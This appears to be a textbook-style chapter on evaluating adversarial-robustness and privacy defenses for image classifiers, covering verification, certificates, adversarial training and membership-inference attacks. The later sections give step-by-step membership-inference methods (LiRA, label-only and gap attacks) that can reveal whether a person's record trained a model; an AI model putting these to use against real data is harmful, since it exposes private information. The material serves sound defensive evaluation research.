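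Designers can also make a strong test much weaker by reporting results selectively. Suppose they try twenty versions of a defense, all weak, against an attack that breaks 95% of weak defenses. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version survives. A reader who sees only that version will think it has passed a severe test.

### Exact verification

For a small enough network, a computer can find the true answer and compare the attack's result with it. Most exact methods for ReLU networks use the fact that each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once a method fixes which units are on, the whole network is linear, and its lowest value is easy to find.

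Suppose a network has one input pixel with an original value of 0.50, and an attacker changes it by d, with a budget of 0.10. The network has two ReLU units, u = ReLU(d + 0.05) and v = ReLU(d), and class A's score exceeds class B's by 0.5 − 4u + 2v.

| Change d | Units that are on | Lead of A | Lowest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 to −0.05 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.05 to 0 | u | 0.3 − 4d | 0.3 |
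| 0 to 0.10 | u and v | 0.3 − 2d | 0.1 |

The lead never falls below 0.1, so no allowed change alters the label. In the last row, the lead reaches zero at d = 0.15, the exact distance to the point where the label can change. An attack that overshoots slightly might return 0.16, but a correct attack can never return less than 0.15.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Verification programs can rule out many of them without checking each one, but this growth helps explain why exact verification can be slow.

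On the small networks that Marro and Lombardi checked, attacks came within about 5% of the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, on average. With a 5% error, an image whose nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.100 would appear safe up to 0.105. The evaluator would be wrong about that image only at budgets between those two values, so the effect on measured accuracy would usually be small.

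That result supports using attacks on ordinary networks, but it is weak evidence about an unusual new defense. Nobody could have predicted from small, simple networks how much AutoAttack would overestimate the robustness of the defense that Zhang and colleagues broke.

### Certificates

A certificate can take much less computation than exact verification if it is allowed to miss some safe images. One simple method computes the range of each unit separately. In the one-pixel network with a budget of 0.10, u lies between 0 and 0.15 and v lies between 0 and 0.10. The worst combination is u = 0.15 with v = 0, which gives a lead of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. That combination can't occur, because v is 0.10 whenever u is 0.15, but the method ignores the connection between the units. It therefore fails to certify the image at this budget, although the image is safe. It can certify the image at any budget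 below 0.075.

For this image, the certificate shows that the distance is at least 0.075, and the attack shows that it is at most 0.16. The true distance is 0.15. Counting over a test set gives similar limits on robust accuracy. If a method certifies the correct label on 30% of images, and another 50% are either misclassified already or broken by an attack, then robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%. The remaining 20% are images that the method did not certify and the attack did not break.

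A wide gap between a model's proven accuracy and its measured accuracy under attack can come from a loose proof or a weak attack, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues compared certified defenses with the best unproven ones using a lower bound on worst-case accuracy for the certified models and an upper bound for the others, which tends to exaggerate the difference.

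Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where both are possible, but note that a certificate usually covers only the images checked. Certifying 600 of 1,000 test images suggests that about 60% of new images from the same source could also be certified, but doesn't show which of them are safe.

A system can partly avoid this problem by computing a certificate for each image it receives. Suppose an attacker has changed an image by no more than ε, and the system proves that changing the received image by up to ε would not alter its answer. The original image is within that distance, so it would get the same answer, which means the attack did not change the result. The answer may still be wrong, because a certificate shows only that the answer is stable.

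No certificate covers an attacker who exceeds the budget, or a fault in the surrounding software. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that researchers had proved secure. Others attacked it by observing how real implementations reported errors, which the proof had not modeled. Herley and van Oorschot still value formal guarantees because a guarantee "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". Someone with a correct certificate no longer has to worry about a cleverer search within the budget, and can focus on whether the budget and the code match the real system.

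### When an attack leaves some accuracy

Without a certificate, an evaluator has to judge whether the accuracy left after an attack is real. Tramèr and colleagues faced this question with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, where their attacks left 11% accuracy for one version and 37% for the other, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images. They thought it unlikely that anyone could lower these figures significantly, and gave four reasons:

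- The defense is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking.
- Attacking a detector without a budget produces recognizable pictures of its class, as happens with other robust models.
- The attacks are simple too, so they are less likely to contain errors or waste the budget.
- Using 200 steps instead of 100, and ten random restarts, lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

The two reasons that concern the defense itself, its simplicity and its recognizable pictures, are weak evidence for the exact figures. The defense already had both features when its designers reported 30% and 55%. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to resist their attacks, partly because of these features. Such features may be evidence of some robustness, but in this case nobody could have told from them that the published figures were 18 or 19 points too high.

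The extra steps and restarts are better evidence, because they show that optimizing the same loss further would have improved the attack little. They cannot show whether a different loss would work better. The designers' attack failed because its loss was poor, and more steps would not have fixed that. Tramèr and colleagues corrected the loss, which makes their figures more believable than the originals. But they did not measure how often their attack would find an adversarial example known to exist, so the size of any remaining error is unknown.

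The researchers who attacked ME-Net reduced its accuracy to 15%, then investigated it more closely. Correcting their attack's false assumption that the preprocessing barely changes an image made the attack slightly worse. Even without the preprocessing, they could not get the classifier's accuracy below 10%, so they concluded that a better attack on the full defense would probably not lower accuracy much further.

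This is reasonable but not conclusive. The 10% comes from an attack that may have missed something. It is also a minimum for the full defense only if the preprocessing doesn't reduce robustness, and ME-Net seemed to reduce it in the adversarially trained version.

A slower version of ME-Net kept 13% accuracy under the same attack. It took about a second to process each image, so Tramèr and colleagues ran no further adaptive experiments on it. There is therefore less reason to think that 13% is close to its true robust accuracy. In exercises for readers, they ask whether a stronger attack could break ME-Net's classifier, and whether someone could push Asymmetrical Adversarial Training below 11% and 37% accuracy.

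## Why did adversarial training survive?

Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255. By 2026, stronger attacks had lowered that figure only to about 44%, while other defenses with reported accuracies of around 50% had fallen to almost zero.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on unmodified images. Mądry and colleagues instead looked for weights that give a low worst-case loss:

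$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is the defender's. One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
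3. Run seven steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, with the weights held fixed.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, still using the correct labels.
5. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss, and discard the altered images.

When the same image comes up again, the attack starts afresh against the new weights.

On the two-pixel classifier, PGD changes the image (0.60, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.60), where the logit of class A is −0.10 and the answer is wrong. Suppose training then moves the weights and the constant by 0.2 times their gradients. The logit $4x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.9$ becomes about $4.05x_1 - 1.94x_2 - 0.795$. At (0.50, 0.60) it is now 0.07, so the classifier gives the right answer. This is still the worst point in the budget, so no allowed change to this image now fools the classifier.

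The last step updates the weights as if the altered image were fixed, although a different alteration may be the worst one for the new weights. Danskin's theorem shows that this shortcut still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

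The network also has to be large enough for adversarial training to work. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

### The attack record

Mądry's team invited other researchers to break their defense. In *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they published the training code but kept one network's weights secret while they collected black-box attacks. They released the weights in December 2017 and began ranking white-box attacks. This network was probably trained separately from the one in the paper, because the same kind of PGD attack left it with 47.0% accuracy instead of 45.8%.

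Later figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defenses with AutoAttack and also records lower results from other attacks.

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017, network in the paper | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| December 2017, released network | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| August 2018, released network | PGD, 20 steps, ten random restarts | 45.21% |
| August 2018, released network | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
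| Late 2020, RobustBench entry | AutoAttack | 44.04% |
| April 2026, RobustBench entry | Lowest result on record | 44.04% |

RobustBench probably tested the released copy of the network, though this is not stated. If so, the total fall is three percentage points, of which random restarts account for 1.8. The figure has not changed since 2020, but researchers may have stopped attacking the network once newer ones overtook it, so the lack of change is weaker evidence than it seems.

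Adversarial training may have held up because it trains models for the robustness that evaluators measure, adds no component that hides gradients, and is easy to test with attacks.

### Training against the quantity that evaluators measure

Many defenses try to improve a property that their designers think is related to robustness, such as disagreement among the networks in an ensemble. An attacker can then look for images that the model misclassifies even though the property holds. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss directly, so if PGD gets close to the true maximum during training, later attacks can't raise the loss much further.

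Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes close to finding the worst-case perturbation. They ran it on individual test images, from 100,000 random starting points for each image. The attack ended at many different places, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme values. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The small fall in accuracy under later attacks supports this conjecture, although random restarts cannot rule out a rare, much worse image that gradient-based attacks miss.

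Training against an attack may also teach the network to defeat that particular attack without making it robust. This has happened repeatedly with FGSM.

### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with single-step attacks instead of PGD, then tested each network with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts.

| Single-step attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
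|---|---|---|
| From the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| From a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| From a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| From a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

They named the failure catastrophic overfitting, because accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes one run in which this happened around the thirteenth pass through the training data. Accuracy under FGSM jumped at the same moment, so a designer who tested only with FGSM would have seen an improvement.

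Wong and colleagues suggest that these networks fail because the training attack tries only some of the changes the budget allows. Suppose a one-pixel image has the value 0.50 and the budget is 0.10. FGSM from the original image can produce only 0.40 or 0.60. A network can learn the right answer at all three values and still be wrong at 0.55, where PGD may find the mistake. If the attack starts from a random point such as 0.45, a step of 0.10 can land on 0.55, and training then corrects the mistake. A step of 0.20 always reaches or passes the edge of the budget, so the pixel is always 0.40 or 0.60 after clipping.

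All four networks were trained on the same min-max objective, yet two of them have no robustness. The objective therefore explains adversarial training's survival only if the training attack approximates the inner maximum well enough. This does not always require a strong attack, since a single step from a random point worked about as well as PGD in this experiment.

However, the single-step method is less dependable than PGD. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that a random-start version also collapsed, but after about 180 passes through the data instead of 30. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), random-start FGSM training gave 35.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 0% at a larger budget.

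### No component that hides gradients

Adversarial training changes only a network's weights, so an attacker can compute gradients through the finished model without replacing or approximating any part of it. Athalye and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network in 2018, reducing its accuracy to 47%, and concluded that the defense does not mask gradients.

Results from transfer attacks agree with this. When Mądry and colleagues computed adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the network, the original kept 64.2% accuracy, compared with 45.8% when they attacked it directly.

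Wong and colleagues also compared attacks with exact verification on small MNIST networks. At a budget of 0.1, a PGD-trained network had 97.7% accuracy under PGD attack and 96.7% by exact verification. A network trained with random-start FGSM had 97.5% and 96.8%. PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples on only about 1% of images. Verification was too slow at the training budget of 0.3 and for anything larger than MNIST, so these results are weaker evidence about CIFAR-10.

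FGSM training shows that an ordinary network can still resist gradient attacks without being robust, so the absence of extra components guarantees nothing. Adding a component does seem to make evaluation less reliable. RobustBench lists three defenses that add one to an adversarially trained network and that looked better than the original under AutoAttack:

| Added component | Original network | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, lowest result |
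|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small deviations from the average in a network's internal values, and attackers got past it with BPDA. They attacked the Stable Neural ODE by computing adversarial examples on the original network and transferring them. In all three cases the apparent improvement vanished, much as it had with ME-Net and k-Winners-Take-All.

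For comparison, RobustBench has eleven entries from ordinary adversarial training whose designers ran a multi-targeted attack in addition to AutoAttack. The extra attack lowered the entries' accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

Some variants without an added component have lost several points of robust accuracy, though. "Free" adversarial training, which reuses each gradient to update both the image and the weights, had a reported robust accuracy of 46.3% and now stands at 41.5% on RobustBench. The fast method of Wong and colleagues fell from 46.1% to 43.2%. (The tested models may differ slightly from those in the papers, since their clean accuracies do.) A newer single-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had 51.3% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack. Claims about adversarial training can also be too high, but these drops of about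 3 to 9 points leave most of the reported accuracy intact.

### An easy target

Anyone with the weights can attack the released network with standard PGD code, so someone would probably have found a serious error in the original evaluation quickly. Within about eight months of the release, outsiders had lowered the network's accuracy by 2.3 points, which is most of the drop known today.

This makes the remaining 44% more believable, but it does not explain why it is that high. A simple defense that was not robust would also have failed early. Ensemble Diversity, for example, was just as easy to attack, and its accuracy fell to zero.

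### Robust only in one norm?

A sceptic could say that adversarial training survived because everyone agreed to attack it in the norm it was trained for. The usual ℓ2 budget on RobustBench is 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. ℓ∞ training never includes such images, and Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness to other kinds of change.

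Mądry and colleagues found some protection outside the training norm. Their MNIST network still had fairly good accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, but they measured this with PGD alone, so its true accuracy could be much lower. In the training norm, the network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3.

The sceptic is right that adversarial training offers only narrow protection. A good score in one norm is weak evidence of robustness in others, which is why MultiRobustBench, a separate leaderboard, tests models against nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths. But the narrow norm cannot explain why adversarial training did better than its rivals, because most of the defenses that failed also used the ℓ∞ norm, often with the same budget, and failed against attacks that stayed within those limits.

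### What it costs

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The two-pixel classifier shows how adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose a second image, (0.48, 0.55), has true class B. The original classifier labels it correctly, with a logit of −0.08. After the training step that protected the first image, the second image's logit is 0.08 and its label is wrong. No classifier could be robust on both images, because (0.55, 0.52) is within 0.10 of each and a classifier can give it only one label.

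The loss of clean accuracy has become smaller. The leading model on RobustBench has 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the leaderboard's ordinary network, but its designers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes a modest loss as a common trade-off.

Seven steps of PGD require seven extra gradient computations for every weight update, so training takes about eight times as much computation. Wong and colleagues measured 83 hours for the original method on a single consumer graphics card. Better learning schedules and lower-precision arithmetic let them reach 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes with PGD and six minutes with the single-step method.

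Adversarial training produces much less robustness on harder tasks. On ImageNet, their networks kept 43% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and 30% at 4/255, the latter being only half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-100 had 23.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smallest of four budgets and 4.1% at the largest.

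### How much further can it go?

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 65.87% in late 2020 to 73.71% in April 2026. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the current leading model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They still trained against ten-step PGD, but used far more data and a larger network. Networks without adversarial training have hardly improved. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy.

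To estimate how far more computing power could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted the results to formulas that, for perfect synthetic data, take the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. The fitted value of E corresponds to a maximum robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited data and computation.

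The formulas also helped them use computation better. The previous record holder's network was too large for its dataset. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third as large scored about one point higher.

Getting close to 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Their record model needed a little over 10^21, so the projection extends to about a billion times more computation than anything they trained. It also covers only one family of networks on one small dataset. The exact ceiling is therefore uncertain, but the slow improvement at the sizes they did test is good evidence that progress through scale alone requires a great deal of computation.

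Some of the remaining error may come from flawed test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 adversarial images the record model got wrong. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people would correctly label every image the model got right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the projected ceiling.

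That agreement is suggestive, but it comes from only three researchers, who had a stake in the result because they were judging their own model's failures. The result supports Fort's complaint that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a person sees. Such changes cannot explain most of the model's errors, however, because the other 1,902 images were still recognizable by the team's own standard.

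Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for those errors. They studied all the images, including meaningless noise, that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 20 or fewer, so almost any image is close to one that the network confidently mislabels. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust had far more than real photographs do. This correlation does not show that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust, and the researchers present the reduction as a likely requirement for robustness rather than a way to achieve it.

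## What do adaptive attacks show about privacy defenses?

Researchers also use adaptive attacks to test defenses that protect a model's training data. The usual attack is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given record was in that data. Revealing that alone can do harm. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients react to a drug. Anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has cancer.

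### Why training records stand out

Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a model is usually more confident about them than about new ones. The simplest attack predicts that any record with a loss below a threshold was in the training data.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) ran this attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% clean accuracy. The attack was 60% accurate on an equal mix of training images and other images. But on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was only 48% accurate. Some images are so easy to classify that a network has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them.

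Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, allows for this by working out what to expect for each record separately:

1. Train many imitations of the target model, called shadow models, on similar data. Include the record in the training data of half of them.
2. Get each shadow model's probability p for the record's correct label and convert it to the score log(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a normal distribution, which the probabilities do not.
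3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. Compute the target model's score s and compare how likely it is under each distribution.

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a model was trained on two photographs, an odd one of a boat on land and an easy one of a boat at sea. All the distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

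| | Average score without the photo | Average score with it | Target model's score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on land | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | about 400 |
| Boat at sea | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | about 1 |

The simple attack would pick the boat at sea as the likelier training image because the model is more confident about it. Under LiRA, the score for that image gives almost no evidence of whether the model trained on it, while the score for the boat on land is about 400 times likelier if the model trained on that photograph than if it did not.

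### Why average accuracy misleads

An attack that can expose a few people with confidence may have the same average accuracy as one that can't expose anyone with confidence. For example, two attacks might target 10,000 people, half of whom are in the training data. The first is always right about ten particular people and guesses at random whether everyone else is in the data. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both are right about 5,005 people on average.

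Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore fix an attack's false-positive rate, the share of records outside the training set that it wrongly labels as training records, at a low value such as 0.1%. They then report its true-positive rate, the share of training records it correctly identifies.

For the boat on land, a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of about 5.1, and 82% of models trained on the photograph would exceed it. For the boat at sea, the threshold is about 9.9, and only 0.2% would exceed it.

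Comparing attacks at a low false-positive rate can reverse their ranking. On CIFAR-10, an older method by Long and colleagues had an accuracy of 53.5%, below the simple attack's 59.4%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, it identified 2.2% of members, while the simple attack identified practically none. LiRA, with 256 shadow models, identified 8.4%.

### Defenses that alter confidence scores

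Early privacy defenses had a fault much like gradient masking. Jia and colleagues' *MemGuard* (2019) doesn't change the trained model, but adds noise to the probabilities it returns. The defense chooses noise that keeps the predicted label the same but makes a neural network trained to detect members of the training set output 0.5, meaning that the example is equally likely to be a member or not. For instance, probabilities of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) might become (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). Jia and colleagues reported that attacks on the defended models did hardly better than guessing.

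Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, replaced the attacking network with simple rules that compare a quantity, such as the confidence in the correct label, with a threshold. The attacker uses shadow models to set a separate threshold for each class. Attack accuracy against MemGuard rose from 50.1% to 69.1% on one dataset and from 50.3% to 74.2% on another.

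Adversarial regularization trains a model to fool an attacking network while it learns its ordinary task. When it was re-tested, attack accuracy rose from about 51% to about 59% on two datasets. The defense did no better than early stopping, the standard practice of ending training before the model fits its data too closely.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues ignored the model's probabilities and used only its labels, because MemGuard leaves the labels unchanged. Their attack measures how much an input must change before its label does, since training records tend to need larger changes. For a linear model, this distance gives the same information as the confidence, because it is proportional to the size of the logit. For example, the two-pixel image (0.60, 0.50) has a logit of 0.5, and its ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example is 0.5/√20 ≈ 0.11.

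A label-only attacker can estimate the distance with a decision-based attack, or add random noise many times and count how often the label stays the same. The table shows the attack accuracies that Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured on four datasets. The label-only column uses the noise method.

| Dataset | Confidence attack, no defense | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, MemGuard | Gap attack, MemGuard |
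|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 73.9% |
| Purchase | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 67.1% |
| Location | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% | 72.1% |
| Adult | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

The gap attack needs a single query. It guesses that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly, so its accuracy depends only on how much better the model does on training data than on new data:

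$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

An attacker who sees probabilities also sees the label, so they can always run the gap attack instead. If a confidence attack reaches 50% accuracy where the gap attack reaches 73.9%, the lower score reflects a weak attack rather than a strong defense. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend this comparison as a check for what they call confidence masking. The same reasoning supports the rule that a white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one.

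MemGuard's designers had tuned their attacks on shadow models that did not use MemGuard, so the attacks relied on high confidence that the defense had hidden. The re-tests refute the claim that MemGuard prevents membership inference, but they are weaker evidence of how much a well-trained model would leak with MemGuard, because the models in the table learned from at most 10,000 records each and fitted them very closely. Both re-tests also relied mainly on average accuracy.

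### Five defenses and the worst-off records

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate can hide serious privacy leaks, because evaluators average it over a whole dataset. Their example is a "name and shame" defense that publishes whether one particular person was in the training data, which leaves that person with no privacy, but reveals nothing about anyone else. On a dataset of 50,000 people, the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most 1/50,000, so the defense passes the usual test.

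Real datasets have a milder version of this problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models to measure LiRA's success on each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members on average across the dataset, but its success rate on the most exposed image was 99.9%. The most exposed images were mislabeled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labeled "truck".

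Training 20,000 models for every defense would take far too much computation. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 canaries, which are records designed to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable real record. They trained 64 models per defense, each on a random half of the canaries and the same 49,500 ordinary images. Each model in turn served as the target, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 16,000 guesses about canaries that were not in the target's training data, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 16 mistakes.

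Canaries have to suit the defense. Images with random wrong labels work as canaries for ordinary training, because a model can learn such a label only by memorizing it, but they don't work for a defense that learns mostly without labels.

Four of the five defenses came from peer-reviewed papers. The fifth, self-supervised learning, is a general training method that Aerni and colleagues included because standard attacks are poorly suited to it. They rebuilt all five and, where a defense had privacy settings, chose the most private ones that kept clean accuracy at or above 88%. The last two columns give the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

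| Defense | How it works | Attack and canaries in the new test | LiRA, random images | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains for lower confidence and randomizes the probabilities it returns | Label-only attack; mislabeled images | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling too low | LiRA; mislabeled images | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Trains a final model on answers from models that had not seen each record | LiRA; mislabeled images with near-duplicates | 6.8% | 52.7% |
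| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns features without labels, then adds a simple classifier | White-box attack on the features; images from another dataset | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | The same, with a different training method | The same | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | Trains a final model only on synthetic images | LiRA; mislabeled images | 1.3% | 72.2% |

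To attack HAMP, the evaluators queried the model on 18 flipped or shifted copies of each image and recorded only whether each predicted label was right, which nearly tripled the attack's success rate on random images. Self-supervised training makes a model's features similar for altered versions of the same image, so they measured that similarity between two versions of each image. With MoCo, this raised the success rate on random images from 2.0% to 23.6%, though part of the increase came from giving the attacker access to the model's internal features. An adapted attack that saw only the final output reached 3.6%.

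They did not adapt LiRA to the other three defenses, so the whole increase for those defenses came from choosing different records. Privacy evaluators therefore have to adapt the choice of records as well as the attack.

The privacy defense SELENA first splits the training data among several models and, for each record, queries only the models that did not train on it. It then trains a final model on their outputs. The first stage provably reveals nothing about a record to someone who queries only that record.

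Suppose, however, that the data contains a photograph of a bird mislabeled "airplane" and a nearly identical photograph labeled "bird". To label the second photograph, SELENA may use models trained on the first, which predict "airplane". The final model learns that label, which reveals that the mislabeled photograph was in the data. SELENA's designers thought such pairs were unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found examples in CIFAR-10.

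LiRA identified only 13.8% of mislabeled canaries without duplicates. With duplicates, it identified 52.7%, close to the maximum possible because the duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When every model trained on the duplicates, LiRA identified 99.7%.

This emphasis on the worst-off record makes sense for privacy because a person whose medical record leaks is not helped by the privacy of everyone else. Robustness testing has no exact counterpart. Robust accuracy is an average over images, and few people object if a model with 50% robust accuracy fails on some images more easily than others.

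The success of a membership inference attack is also harder to verify than that of an adversarial example, because a correct guess about whether a record was in the training data may be luck. Evaluators need many guesses, often over many trained models, to show that an attack works.

### What DP-SGD adds

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. The standard way to train a network with this property is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records and moves the weights accordingly. DP-SGD changes two things:

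1. It computes each record's gradient separately and shortens any that is longer than a fixed limit C.
2. It adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights.

Suppose a mislabeled image has a gradient of length 8, an ordinary image has one of length 0.5, and the clipping threshold C is 1. Without clipping, the mislabeled image would contribute 16 times as much to the weight update as the ordinary one. Clipping shortens its gradient to 1, so it contributes only twice as much. The noise then helps hide its remaining influence.

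The guarantee takes the form of a limit on every possible membership attack:

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

Here ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the perturbation budget, and δ is a very small number such as 0.00001. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify a member more than 0.27% of the time if ε is 1, or 5.5% if ε is 4. Once ε reaches about 7, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains attacks.

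The DP-SGD guarantee covers every record in every dataset, including the most vulnerable, against all attacks, including future ones, whereas a certificate for a classifier usually covers only the images that someone has checked. Designers of privacy defenses therefore have a provable method to compare theirs with, as long as they can accept its lower accuracy.

Aerni and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine high accuracy on CIFAR-10 with even a moderate differential privacy guarantee, such as ε = 8, if all the training data must stay private. Earlier papers had used this limitation to make their own defenses look good. None of the evaluations that Aerni and colleagues re-examined compared its defense with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy.

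Aerni and colleagues used recent improvements to DP-SGD and tuned it for accuracy, giving up its privacy guarantee. They tested it on mislabeled images, images from another dataset and single-color images, and reported the worst of the results.

| Training | Clean accuracy | LiRA, random images | LiRA, worst canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
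| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defense | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

The first two versions had ε values above 3,000 and above 100 million, so their privacy guarantees were meaningless. Yet the medium version leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the other defenses, at almost the same accuracy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues had seen a similar effect earlier, when a very small amount of noise reduced their attack's success rate to chance.

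When DP-SGD has no useful guarantee, the evidence for it, as for other empirical defenses, is that it has withstood the attacks tried so far. Aerni and colleagues used plain LiRA against it because they knew of no stronger attack when only the final model is published, so a better one may exist. But plain LiRA identified over 70% of the canaries under RelaxLoss and data-free distillation, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the whole difference between those defenses and DP-SGD. DP-SGD may do better because it directly limits each record's influence, much as adversarial training directly lowers the worst-case loss.

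DP-SGD's advantage disappears at the highest accuracies. SELENA was more accurate and slightly more private than the third DP-SGD version, though both leaked over half the canaries. Some leakage may be unavoidable at these accuracies, because a model may have to memorize rare training images to recognize similar ones later. The comparison covers only CIFAR-10.

### Disguising the training data

Another approach disguises the records before training. InstaHide (ICML 2020) blends each private image with others, randomly flips the signs of pixel values, and trains an ordinary network on the results. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied this class of defenses under two definitions of privacy. They proved impossibility results for the stronger definition and demonstrated practical attacks on InstaHide under the weaker one.

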